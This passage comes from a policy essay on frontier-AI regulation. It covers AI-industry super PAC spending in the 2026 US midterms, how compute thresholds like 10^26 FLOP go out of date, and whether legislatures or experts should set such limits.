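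Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million ahead of the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

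Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its main donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic stipulated that this money could not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but its chief executive and some of its researchers personally gave to Public First's super PACs. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaign against candidates they consider too close to the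 AI industry.

The side that wanted stronger rules spent more on candidates. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counts $44.4 million from the safety and anti-industry groups against $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies. Both sides had AI industry money, since an AI company and its staff paid for much of the safety side. The two networks also agree on more than their advertising suggests. Both accept some guardrails, and they disagree most over preemption, according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

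### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 mattered more than the general election.

Leading the Future attacked first. It warned in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million by mid-February, and that a Public First group had just put in $450,000 for Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that, a week before the vote,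 spending had reached $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had promised another $3.5 million.

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports final spending of about $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him. Stan puts Public First's share of the support at about $15 million, so allied groups such as Larsen's probably spent the rest. Leading the Future spent more on defeating this one candidate than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

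Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35% to 39%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win was not a defeat for it. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash raised his support. The $19 million spent in his favour explains this at least as well, and nobody can separate the two effects from a single race.

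Leading the Future may have cared less about winning the seat than about discouraging legislators elsewhere from sponsoring bills like Bores's. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". If so, it did not work in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 unanimously less than a month before the primary, while the attacks on Bores were under way. But a deterrent works mainly by keeping legislators from introducing bills, and there is no record of the bills they decide not to introduce.

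### The November midterms

By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, on the Republican Darline Graham. The group ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

Its wins were mostly in safe seats, so its overall success rate is nearly meaningless. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and shows how it inflates the success rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's earlier post, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine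 of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the two industries' money came from cryptocurrency, though. AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge.

The safety groups' results depended largely on party. The Democrats Gage lists as backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who is going to the House of Representatives, but four of the five Republicans she lists lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, including one targeted by both, and all ten lost. But Gage warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Most of these races would probably have ended the same way without AI money.

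Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI did not decide most people's votes, but expects the results to matter in Congress because members will be less afraid of the industry's money. That is plausible, and it depends on whether politicians believe the money can influence elections, even if they are wrong.

Even voters who had a view on AI law would have struggled to express it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm promoted a Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Texas candidate's television advertisement did not explicitly mention AI. A candidate elected this way knows who paid for the advertisements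 but has no mandate from voters on frontier models.

### How far organised interests shape laws

The best-known study of the general question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they recorded the views of people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and how many of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

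Considered separately, support from average citizens, affluent people and interest groups was each associated with a better chance of adoption. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, the effect of the average citizen's view fell almost to zero (0.03), while the effects for affluent people (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) remained large. Changes that four in five affluent people supported passed about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for changes that only one in five supported.

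Critics have mainly challenged the comparison between the affluent and everyone else. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir pointed out that the model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. He argued that because the two income groups usually want the same things, the model would tend to miss the average citizen's influence even where it existed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. Responding earlier to a similar criticism from Peter Enns, Gilens said that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too are represented by coincidence.

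These replies do little to weaken the finding on interest groups, which is the one relevant to lobbying. But that finding may partly reflect groups choosing fights they expect to win. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on and followed them for about four years. The better-funded side won only slightly more often than the other. Usually nothing changed, so the side defending the existing rules won. Their explanation is that lobbyists with very different resources often end up on the same side, and that existing policy already reflects the power of those who shaped it.

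The compute laws fit this second picture fairly well. Opponents did best where they only had to keep something out of the law, such as an audit or a ban, and money on both sides of the Bores race roughly cancelled out. But both studies cover federal policy from before 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs. They provide little evidence about a state legislature facing a handful of companies that know far more about the subject than it does.

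### Influence and information

A legislator who changes a bill after meeting a lobbyist may have given in to pressure or learned something. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying facts, drafting and staff time that the legislators' offices lack. Bores got this kind of help from the AI companies that commented on his draft. Only developers could tell him how they train and test their models.

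One way to separate the two is to ask whether the change would have been convincing if a neutral expert had proposed it. SB 53's exception for publicly available information passes easily, since a model adds little danger by repeating a textbook. The rule that a developer need not report a stolen model until someone is hurt is much harder to defend on its merits, and nobody has made much effort to defend it publicly.

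Accurate information can still mislead if the source chooses which facts to share. A company can detail what an audit would cost, for example, and omit how much compute its models took. Money also affects who gets to meet with officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. The experiment measured only access, so it doesn't show that any vote changed.

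### Would agencies or experts be less exposed?

Agency officials don't need campaign donations, so a super PAC has no direct hold over them. But they do need information, and much of it comes from the companies they regulate. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined 40 fairly routine federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their drafts as business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, studied 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. It found that before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. More contact doesn't necessarily mean more influence, and neither study compares an agency with a legislature deciding the same question. Still, they give no reason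 to expect that moving the decision to an agency would eliminate industry influence.

Industry has lobbied both for and against letting executive bodies settle the details of these laws. In California, trade groups fought to stop the Attorney General from redefining which developers SB 53 covered. In Brussels, Google asked for a code that the Commission would write with industry. Presumably each favored the body it expected to be more lenient.

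Expert panels also have ties to industry. Fei-Fei Li, one of Newsom's three advisers, runs a $1 billion AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025). Yet her group called for independent assessment of risks, and the elected legislators then removed the audits. The experts were firmer than the legislators in this case, perhaps partly because they could only advise. Lobbyists have little reason to target a panel without power, and they would have more if its advice were binding.

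New York's new office may soon provide more direct evidence. If the office proposes a rule requiring companies to report incidents that hurt nobody, the draft, the comments on it and the final rule will show how much the office concedes and to whom.

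## How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date, and who may change it

Lobbyists mostly left the 10^26 figure alone, but the kind of model it covers changes from year to year. Developers train with more compute every year, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They also get more out of each operation, so a capability that once took 10^26 operations soon takes fewer, which is a reason to lower it.

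### More models above the threshold

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate and calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute as they did when the report was published.

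The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low scenario, in which investment stalls and only one or two companies keep building larger clusters, gives 10 and 61. Its high scenario gives 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

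Epoch AI counted only notable models, and it counted a base model and its later versions as one. A law that treats each version as a new model would cover more models. Some forecasts, however, have been much higher than the count so far. Erben, Negele and colleagues charted projections of 25 to 2,007 models above the 10^25 threshold by August 2026, and the count reported in May 2026 was only a little over 30.

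Growth in training compute may also slow. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the length beyond which a longer run makes little economic sense. A new flagship model also doesn't always need more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

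Even if the largest training runs stopped growing, cheaper chips would let smaller companies cross a fixed threshold. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If the rental price per operation fell to match, the run of 10^26 operations that Clark priced at $69 million in early 2024 would cost about $21 million three years later.

### The same capability with fewer operations

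To measure the second trend, researchers can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and see how fast the requirement fell. Or they can fit a statistical model relating compute, performance and date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did the latter for 231 models in 2024. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, so what needed 10^26 operations at the start would need, after three years:

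10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and close to what DeepSeek-V3 took.

Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, now thinks the fall is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he puts it at around tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest prominent estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

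| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

By Ho's best guess, after three years it would take a third of GPT-3's compute to train a model that matches one above today's state threshold. The estimate in the last row is hard to believe over so long a period, because a single A100 chip at full speed could do that much computation in less than three weeks.

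All of these rates are based on little data, because developers rarely publish their compute and no single benchmark stays useful for long. In Ho's table of estimates, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which he co-wrote, yields 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year depending on the method. He also gives an example of how a few data points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold.

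Small developers may also benefit less than the averages suggest. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If savings generally grow with the size of the run, part of the measured progress is available only to companies that train large models, which are above the threshold anyway.

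The exact rate at which compute needs fall matters less to a legislature than one might expect. Whether they fall threefold or tenfold a year, a capability that first requires 10^26 operations will require only 10^25 in one to two years.

### Falling prices are a different measure

Headlines about AI getting cheaper are usually about the price of using a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge account for some of this drop.

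*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the technical part by looking at open models, which face more competition because anyone can run them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It estimates this part at about threefold a year. That figure is similar to the 2024 estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the two, but it concerns the operations needed to answer questions with a model rather than to train it.

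The price of running a model can fall while the compute used to train it rises, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that using roughly 10 times less compute per answer takes 10 to 100 times more compute in training. A model that is cheap to run may therefore be well above a compute threshold, and a legislator who lowered the threshold in step with prices would lower it far too fast.

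### What a count of operations misses

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objected that many techniques greatly improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) tried to estimate how much compute the main techniques save and proposed corrections.

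Distillation can save the most compute for the least effort. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a company could distil a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 6 × 10^24, below every threshold discussed here. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume models built on other models need up to ten times less compute. The larger model must be trained first, so the law still covers it, but may not cover the distilled model, which can end up with a different company that has fewer safeguards.

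Researchers and legislatures disagree about whether reinforcement learning should count toward a model's compute total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, though they acknowledge that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. DeepSeek spent about 20% of its budget for R1 on this stage. Pistillo and Villalobos would count such work once it exceeds 15% of the original run's compute, because smaller amounts seem to make little measurable difference to general performance. The American state laws count all of it, which is simpler and leaves less room for dispute. But even a complete count understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because each operation in this stage improves the model more than the average training operation does.

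A company can also enlarge a model it has already trained instead of starting again, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the training compute. A model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each question can often match one trained with 100 times more compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. Using that much compute on every answer is too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

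Even for the operations that do count, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked McCandlish's remark about its models, for example. Erben and colleagues report that estimates based on chips and on model size can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, so an outsider who puts a model at 6 × 10^25 can't rule out that it exceeds 10^26. Epoch AI has also looked for undeclared large models by checking which ones score as well as models known to exceed 10^25, but a high score may reflect an efficient method instead.

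*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews technical ways to measure compute. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they don't cover a developer that trains in its own data centre. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips themselves would need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more years to come into wide use, by which time the current thresholds will be long out of date.

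### Seven ways to keep a threshold current

Legislatures have tried or considered seven ways to deal with this. The scores are rough judgements.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Low: eight months or more | High | High |
| Delegated act (EU AI Act) | Medium: three to six months after adoption | Medium | Medium: Parliament or Council can veto |
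| Agency rule (SB 1047) | Medium: up to a year between updates | Medium | Low to medium, depending on the limits in the statute |
| Yearly recommendation (SB 53) | Low: a change still needs a statute | High | High |
| Threshold relative to the largest models | High: automatic | Low | Medium: legislators choose the formula, but companies move the number |
| Capability test (SB 1047's early drafts) | High once a test exists | Low: results come after training | Low, unless legislators approve the test |
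| Developer size | High for a company's growth, none for better algorithms | High | High |

The EU's recent amendments to its AI Act are a fair measure of how fast a statute can change. The law firm Osborne Clarke dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, about seven and a half months later. The original Act took more than three years. At the current rate, frontier training compute would have grown nearly threefold between those two dates, while the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by between half and three quarters.

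A faster procedure helps only if officials use it. The Commission has had the power to issue a delegated act since August 2024 but appears not to have done so. Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the conditions for reporting, but at the end of 2024 Pistillo and Villalobos still treated the placeholder of 10^26 as the figure in force.

Yearly recommendations leave the decision to elected members but have no effect if those members ignore them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from August 2026, contrasts such recommendations with the EU's power to amend its threshold. It proposes that Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would rightly focus on capabilities,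 but unelected officials would decide whom the law covers, in consultation with the companies concerned.

An early version of SB 1047 included a capability test of this kind, which covered models that could match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. If the compute needed for that performance fell threefold a year, the test would have covered models trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2027. If it fell tenfold a year, the figure would have been 10^23. Legislators would not have needed to vote again to account for better algorithms. But a developer planning a training run would have had to predict the model's performance, so uncertainty about the rate of progress would have made it unclear who was breaking the law.

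A threshold set relative to the largest training run is the best way to handle the growing number of models. If Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26 now and, at current growth, 5 × 10^26 a year later. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 11 notable models released in 2030 will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, few enough for a regulator to examine closely.

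Erben and colleagues see three problems with a formula that raises the threshold every year. Developers could not plan with certainty, and the leading laboratories could influence the threshold through what they disclose. A company that announced one very large training run might raise the threshold enough to exempt its own smaller models and its competitors'. Basing the formula on the growth trend of several large models would make this harder. The problem they consider most serious is that the formula may not capture gains from better algorithms. As these gains reduce the compute needed for a given capability, a rising threshold would exempt models with that capability even sooner than a fixed one.

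Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards a permanent expert body that would monitor the evidence continuously and publish projections, so that developers can plan training runs lasting two to six months. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models as well as dangerous new ones. They would use other powers to regulate efficient models.

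Political pressure also pushes thresholds upwards. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Companies that a higher threshold would exempt have a clear reason to ask for one, whereas the people a lower threshold might protect don't know who they are. The FRONTIER Act would build this imbalance into law by letting officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

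### How much a legislature may hand over

Constitutional rules limit who may change a threshold. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices between conflicting interests are essential and belong to the legislature.

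Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 probably passes this test, because the essential element is that models with high-impact capabilities carry special duties, and the number only creates a presumption about which models those are. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also sets the purpose of an update, which is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. A general ban on models with a certain capability would require weighing safety against commercial freedom for everyone, so the Commission could hardly add one by delegated act. EU legislators can therefore delegate a compute threshold much more easily than a ban of this kind.

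American federal courts are more permissive. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court struck down laws for lacking one. The Court reaffirmed this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's threshold review and emergency power would probably both survive, because the bill specifies the kind and size of harm officials must consider.

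States have their own rules on delegation, and some are stricter. California's courts require the legislature to decide the fundamental policy and provide safeguards against abuse. The July 2025 version of SB 53 seems to have met that standard, because it listed the factors for the Attorney General to consider and limited any new definition to well-resourced developers at the frontier. The trade groups' complaint about "unfettered" authority was therefore stronger politically than legally.

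A 1968 California case, *Kugler v. Yocum*, bears on relative thresholds. The state's Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles. Alhambra had made the policy choice itself, and Los Angeles had no reason to overpay its own firefighters to raise wages in Alhambra. A compute threshold tied to the largest training run has a weaker safeguard, because the companies it regulates would be the ones moving it. A court might still accept it, particularly if an official verified the figures.

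New York's new office should be more careful about changing the threshold. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks because the city's Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. The office, which is in the Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but replacing 10^26 with its own figure would invite the same challenge. Illinois's courts require the legislature to identify whom an agency may regulate, what harm the legislature wants to prevent and what means the agency may use. An Illinois agency could probably adjust a threshold, but only within a range already set by statute.

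### When a crude filter is good enough

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these flaws. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, because without a threshold regulators would have to examine everyone. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold is a first filter that only has to pick out models for closer testing, and that better measures of risk come too late for regulators to use them in deciding which training runs they should know about.

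The defence is strongest for new capabilities. Developers have usually used efficiency gains to make larger models more capable rather than to save compute, so a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model far above the threshold. Regulators then have a year or two to study it before a model a tenth the size can match it. For that purpose, a threshold of 10^26 can be somewhat too low or too high without much harm.

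A compute threshold works less well as a filter if no further assessment follows. The EU lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. The American state laws have no such procedure, so they rely on light duties and a revenue test to limit the burden when the threshold catches a model that poses little risk. If legislators add audits and minimum standards, a threshold that covers hundreds of models will become expensive for developers and for regulators, whose staff can examine only a limited number.

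The more serious problem is that a threshold can miss dangerous models. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25, but no official in California, New York or Illinois can do the same below 10^26, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would stop at that figure too. A crude threshold is acceptable if it only determines whom to look at first, but in these laws it also determines whom the government may act against at all, so an error of a factor of ten is a real defect.

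Adjusting the threshold would not help if compute stopped being a good indicator of capability. Erben and colleagues say this would happen if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them through later training with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of it in 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a more distant scenario in which algorithms improve until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The threshold would then have to be so low that nobody could enforce it.

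## Whether a legislature is the right democratic channel

An official could revise 10^25 or 10^26 faster than a legislature can, and a panel of engineers might well choose a better number. The case for leaving limits on frontier AI to elected members therefore has to rest on something other than speed or skill. It has four premises:

1. Citizens elect legislators on equal votes, so nobody's opinion starts with more weight than anybody else's.
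2. Legislators debate in public, so people outside the chamber can hear the reasons for a limit and answer them.
3. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly.
4. Legislators can make a company obey.

If all four conditions are true, citizens have in a meaningful sense set the limit themselves. A limit that a company sets for itself meets none of them.

### How the premises fare

Votes are closest to equal in American state legislatures, whose districts must have roughly equal populations. In the US Senate, Wyoming's about 600,000 residents elect as many senators as California's 39 million, and a German member of the European Parliament represents almost ten times as many people as a Maltese one. These old compromises have nothing to do with AI, and every adult citizen still has some say.

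The premise about public debate has the weakest support. The talks in Brussels were closed and the New York Senate voted without discussion, so outsiders were given no reasons they could respond to. California's public hearings were better in this respect, but they did not show who had asked for most of the changes to SB 53.

Voting legislators out only works as a check if voters notice what they did, and few voters followed these laws. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, reports that 30% to 60% of Americans get basic questions about politics wrong in surveys. He still sees a point in voting, because people are about as bad at explaining what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they choose reasonably well by relying on others who know. On this view, a voter who has never heard of a FLOP can still hold a legislator to account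 by following an organisation she trusts. This depends on reliable cues, and advertisements that AI companies' donors pay for but that never mention AI are poor ones.

In New York, voters would also struggle to know whom to blame. Nearly all the senators who removed the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases had earlier passed it, so a New Yorker who wanted the ban can't vote out one group and keep the other. She could blame Hochul, who asked for the change, if she knew about the private talks.

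The premise that legislatures can bind companies is the strongest of the four. SB 53 is in force, and a company that breaks it can be fined. Legislators in two states also voted to ban dangerous releases before their governors intervened.

Legislatures have power over companies and answer to voters who can remove them, a combination that is hard to find. But they have set compute thresholds with much less open reasoning than the democratic ideal requires. They could fix some of this themselves by publishing their reasons for a threshold, recording who requested each amendment, and debating a bill again if a governor rewrites it.

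### What legislators don't know

Few members of any parliament could judge whether 10^26 is a sensible threshold. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubts that a lack of expertise is enough to justify handing decisions to specialists. Elected politicians write detailed tax laws, and they can hire experts. In 2025, Newsom and California's legislators had an expert report to work from, and the resulting law departed from some of its advice, mostly for reasons other than a lack of expertise.

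Getting the relevant facts, which the companies hold, is a harder problem than limited expertise. Even an agency full of engineers wouldn't know how much compute a model took to train unless a statute let it demand the figure, and only a legislature can pass that statute. Legislators' limited expertise is a good reason for them not to revise a threshold every year, but a weaker reason for them not to decide its purpose.

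### People who bear the risk without a vote

If a model trained in San Francisco helped someone release a virus, the epidemic would spread beyond California, and most of the people who died would probably have had no say in the state's laws. California has about 23 million voters (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025, *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*), fewer than 3 in every 1,000 people alive. If people should have a say in decisions that put their lives at risk, California's legislature has only a small part of the mandate it needs. A federal law would also give Texans a say, but not Kenyans, and the EU's law likewise leaves out people who live elsewhere.

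The objection matters because the benefits of AI are less widely spread than the danger. California collects the taxes and gets many of the jobs, so its voters have a reason to accept more risk than the rest of the world would choose.

One reply is that outsiders would be no better off if California did nothing, because the company would then decide alone, and they have no vote in its decisions either. A strict limit in California also protects people in Kenya, although it may delay products they would have liked to use. Their main complaint is therefore against limits that are too weak, which is not a reason to have no limits.

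A law can also cover harm to people who can't vote for the legislature that passes it. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe doesn't require the victims to be Californians. The EU's duties are narrower as written, since providers must assess systemic risks at EU level. But outsiders depend on a legislature's goodwill and have no means of keeping it, and a later majority could amend SB 53's definition to exclude them.

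To give people outside a legislature's territory a direct say, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and her co-authors propose a global assembly of randomly chosen people in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). The assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would then work out policies for their own countries. They expect the United Nations to commission it, and they point to a pilot assembly on climate change that met online in 2021. Such a body would represent the people at risk far better than any parliament does, but it couldn't fine anyone, so national legislatures would still have to turn its conclusions into law. The objection that a legislature represents only its own territory is a strong reason to make treaties and count foreign victims, but it doesn't give any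 legislature a reason to wait.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

If citizens have the right to decide but not the knowledge, one solution is to split the decision. In Christiano's model, citizens choose the aims of society, including the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. Citizens' choices have to be definite enough to guide policy. He leaves the aims to citizens because there are no recognised experts on what a society's aims should be. Some people may think about such questions better than others, but nobody can identify them in a way that everyone else would accept.

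How much harm to tolerate from AI is a question about aims. A 1 in 10 chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 1 million chance of 5 million deaths both average 5 deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse, some would not, and technical knowledge doesn't help settle the disagreement. Whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would identify the models that pose such risks is largely a technical question, which better data could answer.

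The table shows who decides each question under the main laws and bills.

| Law | Which models to examine | How much risk to accept |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators set 10^25, and the Commission can amend it | Each company, under the Commission's supervision |
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | Legislators set 10^26, and only they can change it | Each company, in its own safety framework |
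| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Legislators set 10^26, and a state agency would have updated it | Developers at first, then courts, by the standard of "unreasonable risk" |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Legislators would set 10^26, and an official could raise it | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers, by a standard in the bill |

By Christiano's standard, the laws in force mostly give each decision to the wrong party. Legislators set the compute threshold and left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 1047 came closer to meeting the standard, although "unreasonable" is too vague to count as a definite aim.

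Legislators may set compute thresholds rather than acceptable levels of risk partly to avoid blame. Majone describes a theory that they delegate specific decisions so that they won't be blamed for the results. A politician who set an acceptable probability of mass death would have to defend it after the first accident, but would be unlikely to lose a seat over a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

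The charge needs some qualification, because the state laws' definition of the size of a catastrophe and the EU's list of prohibited uses are both judgements about values. Legislators were wrong to stop at choosing a compute threshold, but choosing one was not a mistake in itself. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes an earlier passage in which Christiano gives the task of "implementing and devising the means" to legislators themselves.

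### Where the division breaks down

If a legislature declared that no model may have more than a 1 in 1 million chance per year of killing 1,000 people, any company could claim that it complied, because developers can't yet estimate such probabilities reliably. Until they can, legislators would have to set a limit that someone can test, such as a ban on models that give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. Writing that test takes expertise, and a small change in its difficulty could permit or forbid a whole generation of models.

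Setting the technical number also requires a value judgement. A threshold of 10^26 might cover 10 companies and miss one dangerous model a year, while 10^25 might cover 40 and miss none. Experts can supply those figures, but deciding whether catching one more dangerous model justifies the cost to 30 more companies involves a trade-off, and Christiano reserves trade-offs for citizens. A legislature could deal with this by telling an agency which kind of error to avoid, instead of just asking it to keep the threshold up to date.

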